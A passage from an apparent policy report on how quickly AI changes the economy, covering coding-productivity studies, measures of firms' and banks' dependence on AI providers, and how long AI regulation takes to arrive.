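AI raised output by 44% in software projects started since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, and the smaller gain could be due to chance. The newer projects also used more modern programming languages, so the age of the code may not explain the difference. Still, a bank with forty years of software should expect a gain closer to 12%.

Faster code writing created a queue at the review stage, because the company's pull requests tripled while the number of people reviewing them grew by only half. The company responded by giving much of the reviewing to AI. The share of pull requests that an AI tool reviewed rose from 19% to 84%, and the share that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share that people commented on fell from 39% to 21%.

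The company rebuilt the way it checks its main product in less than a year, which is deep integration. It is also close to the best case, because the company already worked with AI, set no limit on spending and had many new projects. Its bill for one coding tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month. He and colleagues also warn that counting how many changes are later undone misses security holes and code that becomes hard to maintain, which can take years to show up.

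### Much more code, slightly more software

A count of code changes does not show whether customers got more software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) traced the effect of AI from the first line of code to the finished product. They used records of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, and compared developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers a year earlier.

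The study separated three generations of AI coding tools. Autocomplete suggests code as the developer types, later agents write and edit code while the developer watches, and the newest agents work alone on an assigned task. Together, the three raised the number of commits (saved batches of changes) by 180%, the number of projects developers worked on by 50%, and the number of releases (numbered versions that go out to users) by 30%.

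The table gives the gains from the first two generations 21 to 30 weeks after developers adopted them.

| Stage of work | Gain from autocomplete | Further gain from supervised agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 228% | 741% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% |

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a model in which each stage combines the output of the stage before with human effort. They estimated how easily one can replace the other from the autocomplete figures. The elasticity of substitution came out at 0.25, where 0 would mean fixed proportions, as with cars and steering wheels. With their estimates, the gain at each stage is

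G = (0.75 × A⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3)

Here A is the factor by which the previous stage's output grew. Doubling that output raises the next stage's output by 43%. Making it unlimited raises the next stage's output by only 59%, because people have not sped up. Applying the formula five times, from lines of code up to releases, shows that unlimited free code would raise releases by about 9%.

Supervised agents raised releases by 20%, roughly twice that ceiling, so they must have helped with more than typing. This supports the fast view. But putting the 65% rise in pull requests into the same formula for the two remaining stages predicts 21% more releases, almost exactly the measured gain. One would expect this result if agents helped up to the pull request and not afterwards. The formula is less accurate for the stage in between, where it predicts 34% more projects and the study found 26%. Demirer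 and colleagues call the model highly stylised, so these calculations are only suggestive.

Customers seem to have gained even less. The number of new iPhone apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month to about 100,000 by April 2026. But total use of each month's new apps in their first three months did not rise on Apple's, Google's or Chrome's store. On Apple's, the share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%. Either many of the new apps are poor, or people have no more attention to give them.

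Quartz (2026) points out two limits of the study. The study leaves out the software that companies write for their own use, which is a large part of the industry and does not compete for anyone's spare time. Some of the missing releases may also just be late, since code may ship months after it is written and agents that work alone became widely available only in mid-2025.

The two studies differ on whether better models help people who already use AI, as the argument about easy upgrades requires. Demirer and colleagues followed developers who adopted Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, within three weeks of its release. Their gains levelled off while Anthropic's Opus 4 and 4.1 models were the newest, then rose sharply once Opus 4.5 came out. The study by He and colleagues found that AI users gained no more than non-users after any of three model releases. But by the last release only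 36 developers in its data still worked without AI, and the comparison could not detect any improvement that reached everyone at once. The evidence for easy upgrades is therefore reasonably good, at least in coding.

### How quickly the agents are improving

METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task it has a 50% chance of completing, where length is the time a skilled human would need. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that this horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months on METR's largely software-based tasks, which is about a tenfold increase a year. The best public models now reach up to 27 hours, so another year at the same pace would take them to about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks.

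The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than their absolute length. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data in several ways and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%. A systematic error in the human completion times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but at this growth rate that is only about four months of progress.

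A bigger problem is that test tasks are tidier than real ones. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares projections from METR's tests with the length of tasks that models complete 80% of the time inside OpenAI and Google. The projections were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. If ability at real work grew as fast as test scores, a gap that size would mean a delay of about a year and a half, much shorter than the decades electrification took. But Naam finds that OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly than the projections between June and October, so the delay is lengthening.

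AI may be speeding up model development. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) summarises METR's study of this at Anthropic ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, or AI helping to build better AI). METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably caused most of the acceleration. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) adds that METR had no decisive evidence of the cause.

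Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a more modest effect. AI wrote most of the laboratory's production code, but a human still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, and the laboratory saw no significant speed-up in its overall progress. But a month later its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

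Faster AI research would shorten only part of a firm's delay in adopting AI. Suppose a hospital needs six years to rebuild a process around AI, and spends three of them waiting for models it can trust. If models improve twice as fast, the wait falls to a year and a half and the total to four and a half years. The other three years, for contracts, training and approvals, shrink only if agents can do that work. Sarma and colleagues note that capabilities could therefore advance quickly inside laboratories while the economy hardly changes, leaving outsiders knowing little about what the newest systems can do.

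The acceleration may not be general either. Epoch AI finds it mostly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, so developers can train models by trial and error on a huge scale. Much of the work of changing a firm cannot be checked this way.

### Deciding and delivering

Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, offer an explanation of why so much code produces so few releases. They describe software work as a "decide-execute-deliver sandwich", in which engineers decide what to build, then design and write it, then test it, fit it into existing systems and answer for the result. AI has shortened the middle stage, but the first and last remain, along with the human understanding they require.

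Writing code is only part of a software developer's job. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a review of studies in which developers spent between 9% and 61% of their time on it. They argue that decision-making is hard to automate because it depends on users' needs, market demand and which of an organisation's priorities matter most. They also expect people to move on to competing over harder decisions, because a decision that every firm can delegate to AI no longer gives any of them an advantage.

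METR's latest tests suggest that AI models still struggle with work that requires judgment. When METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

Another piece of their evidence is weaker. To show that agents need close supervision, they say that only 44% of the code agents write survives into what developers save. A version of the study they cite, *SWE-chat* (2026), gives 59.4%. Developers discard a lot of the code in either case, but a higher survival rate means less work for the supervisor.

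The best reply comes from the study that Narayanan and Kapoor use as their main evidence, in which Demirer and colleagues observe that each generation of tools has reached further along the chain. Autocomplete helped only with writing code, whereas the newest agents submit whole pull requests. If later agents also take over testing and release, the gap between code and finished software may narrow. *AI is Not Normal Technology* draws a parallel with chess. After losing to a computer in 1997, Garry Kasparov argued for years that a human and a computer together would beat the strongest computer alone, but by about 2013 the human added nothing. Chess has fixed rules and a clear winner, though, unlike a hospital's choice of its next records system.

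Delivery is different because Narayanan and Kapoor's argument there depends partly on choice. They argue that even if AI became reliable enough to ship software alone, societies could use law, norms and policy to keep people accountable. Firms may not follow that recommendation. Narayanan and Kapoor think badly supervised agents are rare enough that their failures make the news. Yet the company that He and colleagues studied routinely let almost a third of its pull requests go without human review to keep up. AI reviewed most of the company's code, so this was not reckless, but competition can evidently reduce the human role in delivery without anyone deciding to end it. Narayanan and Kapoor do call the lack of data on poorly supervised use a critical gap.

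### A measurement that would separate the two views

The number of human hours behind each release that customers use would distinguish the two views better than any count of code. Suppose that before AI, designing and writing code took 40% of a firm's hours, and deciding and delivering took the rest. On Narayanan and Kapoor's account, AI shortens only the designing and writing, so hours per release should fall towards 60% of their old level and stop there. If they fell to 30%, agents would have to be doing much of the deciding or delivering.

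Current evidence is well above such a floor. The developers in Demirer and colleagues' study made 30% more releases, so they spent 23% fewer hours on each one if they worked as long as before.

The count has to include the hours people later spend repairing a release, or a firm could look efficient by checking less. It also has to compare releases of similar size, because developers may use their spare time to build more into each one. Hours will sometimes stay high because a law or a contract requires a person to sign off, rather than because agents fail. Comparing firms with and without such a requirement would show how much of the delay regulators control.

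Google DeepMind's 88% is the nearest published figure, and quarterly updates would be useful. But a change that needed one sentence of guidance counts the same as one that needed a day of an engineer's time, so the figure could stay at 88% while the human hours behind it fell by half.

Researchers should report the hours separately for old and new software. The company that He and colleagues studied gained almost four times as much in its newer projects as in its older ones. If that pattern holds elsewhere, AI will shorten the lag mainly for firms that start afresh, and the speed of change in an industry such as banking will depend on how easily new firms can enter it.

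## When use becomes systemic dependence

An established bank that reorganises slowly can still come to depend on AI quickly. It becomes dependent once it can no longer work without AI, which can happen gradually, without anyone deciding on it, and without the redesign of core processes that deep integration requires.

### How a convenience becomes a necessity

Before the plumbing parts wholesaler had AI to read its emailed orders, four clerks typed in 100 orders a day, 25 each. In the first months with AI, the clerks get used to not typing in orders, but they could start again the next morning, so an outage costs the firm almost nothing.

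Then the firm removes the old process. Three clerks leave, the firm doesn't replace them, and it cancels the old order-entry software. Now an outage leaves one clerk entering 25 orders a day while 75 pile up. After three days, 225 orders are waiting. The AI could clear that backlog overnight once service returned, but a six-week outage would force the firm to hire and train new clerks.

Later the firm loses the skill as well. The last clerk who knows what a customer means by "the usual valves" retires, and the replacement has only ever checked the AI's entries. Hiring more staff would no longer be enough, because nobody could teach them the job.

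The software company that He and colleagues studied seems to have taken early steps toward dependence, since people reviewed a shrinking share of its code and few developers still worked without AI. The study doesn't show whether the developers who used AI could still work without it if they had to.

So far only the wholesaler has a problem, since plumbers can buy their valves elsewhere. The problem becomes systemic when the other wholesalers rely on the same provider. Suppose each of ten wholesalers loses its AI on 1% of days. If they use ten unrelated providers, they will practically never all fail on the same day. If they share one provider, all ten fail together on 1% of days, and plumbers can't buy valves from any of them.

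Each wholesaler has the same amount of downtime in both cases. The shared provider may be more reliable than ten small ones, so each firm has good reason to choose it. No firm bears the harm that its choice adds for everyone else, which is the main argument for regulators to get involved.

### Dependence that surveys and productivity figures miss

A firm can become dependent on AI without becoming more productive. Suppose a bank replaces its old fraud checks with an AI system that costs the same, needs the same staff and catches the same amount of fraud. Its output per hour doesn't change. But once the bank switches off the old checks, it can't safely process payments without the AI.

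Some ways of using the time AI saves protect a firm from becoming dependent on it. If the letting agency's clerk uses the saved hour to work at a gentler pace, the clerk can go back to writing flat descriptions by hand. If the agency cuts a clerk's job instead, measured productivity rises, but the agency loses that spare capacity.

Firms can also depend on AI without knowing it. A dental practice might tell the Census Bureau that it doesn't use AI, even though its booking software uses a model to allocate appointments. If the model failed, the practice would struggle to book patients.

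Even firms that know they use AI may not know who developed the underlying model. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its Composer 2 model on a base model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The public learned this only after an independent developer identified the base model, according to *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), a report by the Indian news agency IANS on an investigation by two US House committees.

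Payment records can miss dependence too. IANS reports that DoorDash, the food delivery company, had approved and deployed 25 families of Chinese models without paying their developers. The models were open-weight, meaning that anyone can download the numerical values a model learned in training and run it on their own servers.

### Four things to measure

Four measurements would show how dependent firms are. The table applies them to the wholesaler after it has lost its clerks.

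| Sign | What to measure | The wholesaler |
|---|---|---|
| Concentration | Share of critical AI services that rely on one provider | Seven of its nine main competitors use the same provider |
| Switching time | Time from losing the provider to having a working replacement | Six weeks |
| Criticality | What stops if the function stops | Nothing leaves the warehouse |
| Fallback | Whether the firm has recently run the function without AI | Never, since it cancelled the old software |

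The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of financial regulators internationally, has proposed indicators for the first three. Its *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) suggests counting the critical AI services that rely on a single provider or on closely connected ones, and the systemically important institutions whose critical operations rely on outside AI services. It also suggests comparing the cost and performance of rival models to judge how easily one could replace another.

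Price and performance are a weak guide to how long switching models takes. Even if two models have the same price and test scores, the wholesaler would still have to reconnect its customer records and find out which orders the new model misreads. A more informative test would be to switch the AI off for a day and count the orders that leave the warehouse.

### How much one outage would touch

Suppose that 60% of firms use AI, that those firms rely on it for 20% of their critical functions, and that one provider has 45% of the market. If that provider goes down, the share of all critical functions affected is

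0.6 × 0.2 × 0.45 = 0.054, or 5.4%

This assumes that firms have similar numbers of critical functions, that the provider's share of critical uses matches its market share, and that no firm has a working fallback. If half of the affected functions had a working fallback, the figure would fall to 2.7%.

The adoption rate matters less as it approaches its ceiling. If every firm used AI and nothing else changed, the outage would affect 9% of critical functions. If adoption stayed at 60% but those firms relied on AI for 60% of their critical functions, it would affect 16.2%. Surveys that count adopters would capture only the first change.

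The 45% share may understate concentration, because AI providers often rent computers from the same few cloud companies. If a second provider with 25% of the market runs on the same cloud as the first, a failure of that cloud affects 8.4% of critical functions. An average across the economy also understates the risk to the most exposed industries. If 90% of firms in an industry use AI for half of their critical functions, and 70% of that use goes to one provider, an outage at that provider affects 31.5% of the industry's critical functions.

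Using several providers doesn't necessarily help. Suppose every firm has ten critical functions, and each adopter runs two of them on AI. If each adopter buys both from one provider, the outage hits 27% of firms, and each loses two functions. If adopters choose a provider separately for each function, the outage hits about 42% of firms, and most of them lose one. Either way, 5.4% of all critical functions fail, but if losing any one of them stops a firm, more firms stop in the second case. Using several providers would reduce the damage only if each function could move to another provider when its own failed.

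The arithmetic also leaves out how long an outage lasts, which can turn a payments failure from an annoyance after ten minutes into a crisis after a week. Multiplying the share of functions by the hours until each one works again would give a better measure, but that requires knowing how long firms take to switch.

### Outages so far

In December 2024 a faulty update took down ChatGPT and OpenAI's API for more than four hours. The update had overloaded the control system that OpenAI's engineers needed to reverse it, which slowed the repair. A firm can make the same mistake if its fallback relies on the service it is meant to replace.

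Researchers know less about how such outages affect other organisations, and the best evidence concerns financial markets. The Financial Stability Board cites a 2024 working paper by Qiang Cheng, Pengkai Lin and Yue Zhao, who found robust associations between ChatGPT outages and trading volume, the variability of returns, and the gap between buying and selling prices. Some investors therefore seem to have relied on ChatGPT enough for outages to show up in market data within two years of its release.

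That is evidence of use in trading, not of systemic dependence, because investors could wait or do their own reading, and markets kept working. Outages may also be more likely when many people are using the service, such as on days with a lot of news, and the news would affect trading anyway.

### Banks and their suppliers

Finance is the best-documented sector because its regulators already track what banks buy from outside suppliers, but even there the evidence on dependence is thin. The Financial Stability Board surveyed its members in early 2025 and received 28 responses, from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation. A large majority of respondents collected data on AI adoption, but only a few asked how critical the AI applications were. Most reporting schemes were voluntary for firms, and authorities defined AI differently.

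The Financial Stability Board concluded that banks and other financial firms were adopting generative AI cautiously, with "apparently limited use" for critical functions so far. That finding is tentative because few authorities had asked about such use. The Board also found that financial firms would struggle to afford the staff and computing power to build these models themselves, so they often have to use an outside supplier's model or go without generative AI.

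The Bank of England reached a similar view a few months later in a letter to Parliament's Treasury Committee, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (Breeden, 2026). Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, wrote that financial firms had not yet adopted advanced AI in a way that would present systemic risk. But she expected the risks to increase, "potentially rapidly", because firms intended to use more of it.

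The Bank watches four areas: AI in banks' and insurers' main financial decisions, AI in financial markets, operational problems at AI suppliers, and cyberattacks. Only the supplier problems are about outages. In financial markets, many firms could get into trouble while every model is working. If the AI agents of ten investment funds respond to bad news in the same way, they may all sell at once and push prices down further. Breeden reported that the Bank was working with foreign counterparts to simulate when trading agents would behave like this. The Financial Stability Board found little evidence that such behavior had occurred so far.

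By July 2026 the Bank of England was calling AI a growing threat to financial stability, Milliken and Seers report in *Bank of England sees growing risks to financial stability from AI*. They cite investors' heavy bets on AI and banks' greater vulnerability to cyberattacks. Both risks can arise even if banks don't depend on AI themselves.

Britain has also begun to supervise suppliers directly. Under its critical third parties regime, the Treasury names suppliers whose failure could threaten the financial system, and three regulators then oversee them jointly. The Treasury Committee had pressed the Treasury to name the major AI and cloud companies by the end of 2026. In July the Treasury named the first four, the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle (International Adviser, *UK watchdogs to oversee tech providers operating in UK financial services*). In November it added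 five more, including BlackRock and Bloomberg (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*).

The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, sets up a similar regime. It lets European supervisors oversee critical technology suppliers and requires financial firms to keep a register of their technology contracts. The registers are the most useful part for measuring dependence, because they can show that many banks rely on the same company.

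Oversight can make a cloud company less likely to fail and quicker to recover, but neither regime gives banks a second supplier, and banks remain responsible for their own fallbacks. The bigger gap may be in oversight of the AI models and software that banks run on the cloud. A bank can get its model, software and cloud from three different companies, and a regulator that oversees only the cloud will not prevent a faulty update to the model.

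### A study of American banks

The evidence does not support the conclusion in *The Innovation Tax* (Kikuchi, 2026) that AI has made the largest American banks "algorithmically coupled", so that a fault in a widely used model could hit them all at once.

Kikuchi counts a bank as having adopted AI in any quarter when its filings with the US securities regulator contain certain keywords. The full list includes "digital transformation" and "robo-advisor", which long predate ChatGPT. A bank that merely warned investors about AI could count as an adopter, although the paper reports similar results when it excludes routine risk warnings.

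Kikuchi then tests whether a bank earns more when its peers adopt AI, and finds a strong link for large banks. Their return on equity (profit as a percentage of shareholders' capital) was about 3.1 percentage points higher if all of a bank's peers had adopted AI than if none had, before counting any feedback between banks. Kikuchi interprets this as banks learning from one another and so becoming synchronised.

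But the study defines a bank's peers by size, not by whether they use the same AI supplier, and Kikuchi acknowledges having no data on suppliers. The study therefore treats two banks of equal size as closely connected even if they use entirely different models, and a large and a small bank as barely connected even if both rely on the same one. Large banks' profits also move together for other reasons, such as the effect of interest rates on their mix of business. The analysis removes shocks that hit every bank equally, but not those that hit only large ones. Higher profits among peers would also not show that they would fail together.

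The sample sizes raise further doubts. The study starts with 809 banks but has complete data for only 126, of which 41 adopted AI. It reports 24,270 observations for its main regressions, although it has return on equity figures for only 13,777. It also reports 24,270 for each of the separate regressions on large and small banks, which cannot be right if each covers only part of the sample.

A second analysis estimates that adopting AI lowered banks' return on equity by 4.3 percentage points, about 40% of the 10.8% average. It compares 10 adopters with 36 other banks from early 2023, when Silicon Valley Bank failed and many smaller banks came under pressure. Kikuchi's test of the method is that adopters should not differ from the comparison group before they adopt, but they did. Their returns were already falling, then rose sharply in the quarter when they first mentioned AI. The paper interprets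 this pattern as a J-curve, but it is the opposite of what we would expect if adoption caused the loss.

It is still plausible that shared models create shared failures, but testing this would require a list of which banks use which model for which function. As a first step, the Financial Stability Board has proposed counting the financial institutions that use each widely used model.

### Chinese models in American products

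In November 2026 the Republican chairmen of two House committees warned that American companies were becoming dependent on Chinese open-weight models. They said that if those models became established, removing them would take several years and cost taxpayers billions (Smalley 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*).

The precedent behind those numbers is telecoms equipment. According to the joint report published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), a House committee warned about the Chinese manufacturers Huawei and ZTE in 2012. Mostly small and rural carriers kept buying their equipment because it was cheap and worked well, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. The chairmen's foreword says that replacing AI models would take months, but that tracing them is far harder than locating a piece of equipment.

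DoorDash's experience supports the shorter estimate. It told investigators that replacing one Chinese model, which it had built into a larger system, could take six months, but it could move most of its other uses to other models almost immediately. Airbnb relies on customised Chinese models for about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and for summaries of roughly 250,000 support cases and calls, IANS reports. These figures don't show how long Airbnb would need to switch.

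Replacing a model could take years rather than months when it is hidden inside other products. Suppose a software company builds a scheduling tool on a Chinese model, a second company builds the tool into its hospital software, and a hospital runs its wards on that software. If each needs six months to replace and test its part, and each has to wait for the one before, the hospital will need a year and a half to stop using the model. The work can't start until somebody discovers the model. The chairmen therefore propose an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product, which would shorten the search but not the replacement.

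Open weights also mean that a firm doesn't depend on the developer to keep a model running. Airbnb runs its customised Chinese models on servers in the United States, so a Chinese developer can't switch them off and an outage in China wouldn't affect them. The chairmen point out that new licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. Those changes could cut a firm off from better versions, but it could keep running the version it has. A firm is more likely to lose its models suddenly because the US government bans them or someone discovers a serious security flaw.

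The investigation's company evidence came from only three firms, all of which the committees approached because they used Chinese models. It is good evidence that dependence on these models can go unnoticed, but it can't show how common that dependence is. House Homeland Security Committee chairman Andrew Garbarino and his co-author John Moolenaar also want the government to support American open-weight models, and their case is stronger if removing Chinese models is slow and expensive.

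### Consumers who depend on a companion

Individuals can also come to depend on AI, but in a different way. Someone who uses ChatGPT to look things up can switch to Gemini in a minute, but someone who has talked to the same chatbot character every night for a year can't, because another company's chatbot doesn't have the same personality or remember the conversations.

Character.AI let people create and talk to such characters. Its young users treated them as friends, therapists, confidantes and sometimes romantic partners, according to *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Dupré, 2026). Several families sued the company, including the mother of a 14-year-old boy who died by suicide after forming an intense attachment to one of its characters. The company settled the cases in early 2026 and filed for bankruptcy in October.

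Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, a firm formed weeks earlier, won the auction for the Character.ai platform with a bid of more than $32 million, according to the company's announcement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). If the court approves the sale, adult users will keep their accounts, characters and chat histories. Under-18s' accounts will not transfer, so those users will lose whatever they still have on the platform.

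Attorneys general from 42 states objected to the sale on privacy grounds. Dupré reports that, according to them, the data cover more than 21 million American accounts, including 2.1 million belonging to minors. Their objection shows how consumer protection can conflict with continuity. The chat logs are among the most sensitive data a company can hold, so deleting them would protect the user's privacy. But they are also what a dependent user would least want to lose, because deleting them would end the relationship.

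The number of accounts does not show how many people are dependent, since many users may have tried a character once and left. The closure of Character.AI would have harmed individuals, most of all those with the fewest other people to talk to. It would not have been a systemic failure, because no hospital or bank needed it in order to operate.

The four measurements for firms therefore need adapting for companion services. A companion service can have a tiny share of the market and still be irreplaceable to its users, so market concentration is a poor measure of their dependence. Users who lose the service fall back on other people rather than a rival provider. Advance notice of a closure and a way to export conversations would help them more than a second supplier.

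## How long rules take to arrive

A rule requiring the wholesaler to keep a way of working without AI would cost it very little while its clerks can still type in orders. Once the last of them has retired, the firm would need months of hiring and training to comply. But in the early months nobody can tell whether the rule is worth having, because no outage has yet stopped a warehouse.

David Collingridge, who studied technology policy at Aston University in Britain, argued in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology* that a technology is easy to change early on, but people then know too little about its harms to justify changing it. By the time the harms are apparent, "control has become costly and slow". This is known as the dilemma of control, or the Collingridge dilemma. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, the dilemma arises because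 a technology's effects become evident only as people deploy it widely and build it into social and economic life, and by then it is hard to remove.

Collingridge proposed ways to deal with his dilemma, but Genus and Stirling (2018) argue in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that later writers often cite the dilemma and neglect his remedies. He advised governments to keep several technical options open and to prefer technologies whose mistakes people can find quickly and fix cheaply. He was most wary of projects with long lead times, large units, heavy capital costs and specialised infrastructure, such as nuclear power stations and the American space shuttle. By that standard, a data centre is much harder to control than a chatbot subscription.

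### Objections to the dilemma

Some critics say that Collingridge separated technology too sharply from society, as if engineers finished a product and society then reacted to it. Genus and Stirling cite the argument that people work out what a technology is for while it is still developing, so they have many chances between "too early" and "too late" to steer it. Collingridge replied that the story of technology "obviously involves its social and institutional aspects as well".

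AI partly supports these critics' view. Developers update their models several times a year, and a change to a model on the developer's own servers reaches every user at once. This kind of control stays easy however many users there are. It is harder to change what customers have built around the model, so the dilemma applies much more strongly to deep integration than to chatbot use.

Collingridge also left open who should control a technology. Genus and Stirling note that he did not explain how to identify the people it will affect, or how to give them influence over decisions when other interests are more powerful. A government may know about a harm and have a cheap remedy, yet do nothing because the firms that would pay for it object.

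Regulators are also rarely completely ignorant of a new technology at first, as Collingridge acknowledged. Experience with similar decisions can prevent large mistakes even when nobody understands the technology in detail. In early 2023, data protection officials could not have predicted what chatbots would do to employment, but they knew the risks of collecting personal data without a legal basis.

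### The three parts of the rule lag

Recognition runs from the first sign of a problem to the first formal step towards a rule, such as introducing a bill. Rule-making lasts until the bill becomes law. Implementation lasts until someone must comply with the law's duties.

The first sign of a problem with AI is hard to date, so the table starts from ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022. This makes recognition look slower than it was, because the release was not itself a problem. All figures are in months, rounded.

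| Rule | ChatGPT's release to bill | Bill to law | Law to binding duty | Total since ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy's order against ChatGPT | None needed | None needed | None needed | 4 |
| EU duties for general-purpose models | Bill came 19 months before ChatGPT | 39 | 12 | 32 |
| California's SB 53 | 25 | 9 | 3 | 37 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 27 | 10 | 12 | 49 |
| EU duties for high-risk uses | Bill came 19 months before ChatGPT | 39 | 40 | 60 |
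| Illinois's audit duty | About 43, including the bill's passage | (see left) | 18 | At least 61 |

Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data on 30 March 2023. Ten days earlier, a bug had let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations. The authority also objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for using personal data to train its models and no way to check users' ages. OpenAI blocked access from Italy, added an age check and a form for objecting to the use of personal data, and restored the service on 28 April.

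The authority could act in days because it was applying the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law. The European Commission proposed that law in January 2012 and it applied from May 2018, so Italy's four-month response depended on more than six years of earlier work. Relying on a privacy law also limited what the authority could do, since such a law offers no remedy for most of the other harms that chatbots might cause.

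California's SB 53 requires the largest AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) dates the bill's introduction to 7 January 2025 and the governor's signature to 29 September. The law's requirements took effect on 1 January 2026, 37 months after ChatGPT's release but only about a year after the bill's introduction.

Legislators worked on the central provision, the transparency requirements, for even less than that year. Senator Scott Wiener announced the requirements as amendments on 9 July 2025, half a year after introducing the bill (*Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*). Governor Gavin Newsom signed them into law less than twelve weeks later.

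But SB 53 was Wiener's second attempt. He introduced a broader bill, SB 1047, in February 2024, and Newsom vetoed it that September. Tech Policy Press' *California Signed a Landmark AI Safety Law* quotes Newsom's warning that the bill "could give the public a false sense of security" by covering only the most advanced models. Newsom then convened a group of researchers, whose recommendations Wiener used in the July amendments to SB 53. Counted from the first bill, California needed almost two years to get a binding duty. About eleven of the 25 months that the table assigns to recognition were really spent making a rule that failed.

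New York and Illinois followed with similar laws, which the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with California's. New York's RAISE Act was introduced in March 2025, Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, and its duties start on 1 January 2027. Illinois's law, signed in July 2026, takes effect the same day, but its requirement for annual independent audits of large developers starts only in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Audits take longer to arrange than publishing an existing document does, because they require auditors and a standard to audit against.

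The European Union took much longer to turn a proposal into binding duties. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the Act entered into force in August 2024. Its first duties, bans on practices such as social scoring, applied from 2 February 2025, almost four years after the proposal. Yet the EU's duties for makers of general-purpose models, the kind behind ChatGPT, applied five months before California's. The original proposal had no chapter on such models. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, added one during negotiations, so they did not have to start a new bill after ChatGPT appeared.

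Which government was faster therefore depends on the measure. California was about twice as fast from first bill to first duty, even counting the vetoed SB 1047, but the EU was faster from ChatGPT's release to a duty on its maker. The second measure better reflects how soon a rule could arrive after a new problem appears, but it favours any government that happened to have a suitable bill under way.

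### Cars and social media

Ford began selling the Model T in October 1908, and President Lyndon Johnson signed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act in September 1966, almost 58 years later. The first federal safety standards for new cars, including one for seat belts, took effect in January 1968.

The 58 years do not show that lawmakers have become nineteen times as fast. American states were registering cars and licensing drivers before the Model T existed. The 1966 law regulated the design of the car itself, which is more demanding than what SB 53 requires of AI developers. A fairer equivalent would be a law requiring carmakers to publish their safety plans.

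Ignorance of the harm cannot explain the delay either. More than 30,000 Americans died on the roads in 1930. But safety campaigns and state laws concentrated on careless drivers and poor roads, and carmakers had a strong incentive to encourage that focus. A House subcommittee began hearings on traffic safety in 1956, ten years before the law passed. In November 1965 the lawyer Ralph Nader published *Unsafe at Any Speed*, which argued that manufacturers were selling cars they knew were dangerous. General Motors hired private detectives to investigate Nader, and its president had to apologise before a Senate subcommittee in March 1966. Johnson signed the law less than six months later.

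For cars, recognition took decades because people disagreed about what caused the deaths and who should pay to prevent them. This counts against the simplest reading of Collingridge, in which a lack of knowledge delays control. His second point also needs qualifying. By 1966 Americans depended heavily on cars, but manufacturers could still add seat belts and padded dashboards to new models at modest cost. Rebuilding the suburbs so that people could live without a car would have been much harder.

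Social media shows a similar pattern over a shorter period. Facebook opened to the general public in September 2006. The British government published its plan for a law on online harms in April 2019, Parliament passed the Online Safety Act in October 2023, and the first duties to deal with illegal content took effect in March 2025.

| Stage | US car safety | British online safety |
|---|---|---|
| Mass-market start to first formal step | 48 years (1908 to the 1956 hearings) | 12.5 years |
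| First formal step to law | 10 years | 4.5 years |
| Law to first binding duty | 16 months | 17 months |

Implementation took about the same time in both cases, although they were nearly sixty years apart. Almost all the difference in total time came from the period before governments agreed to act. Two cases cannot establish a rule, but Australia's ban on social media accounts for children under 16 fits the pattern. The government introduced the bill in November 2024, Parliament passed it within about a week, and the ban applied from December 2025. The formal process took just over a year, and the platforms were about two decades old by the time it ended.

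### What makes rules fast

Regulators can act fastest when they use existing powers. In January 2026, sexualised images of real people made with Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, spread on the social network X, and the European Commission opened a formal investigation the same month. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) notes that the Commission used the Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms that contains little about AI.

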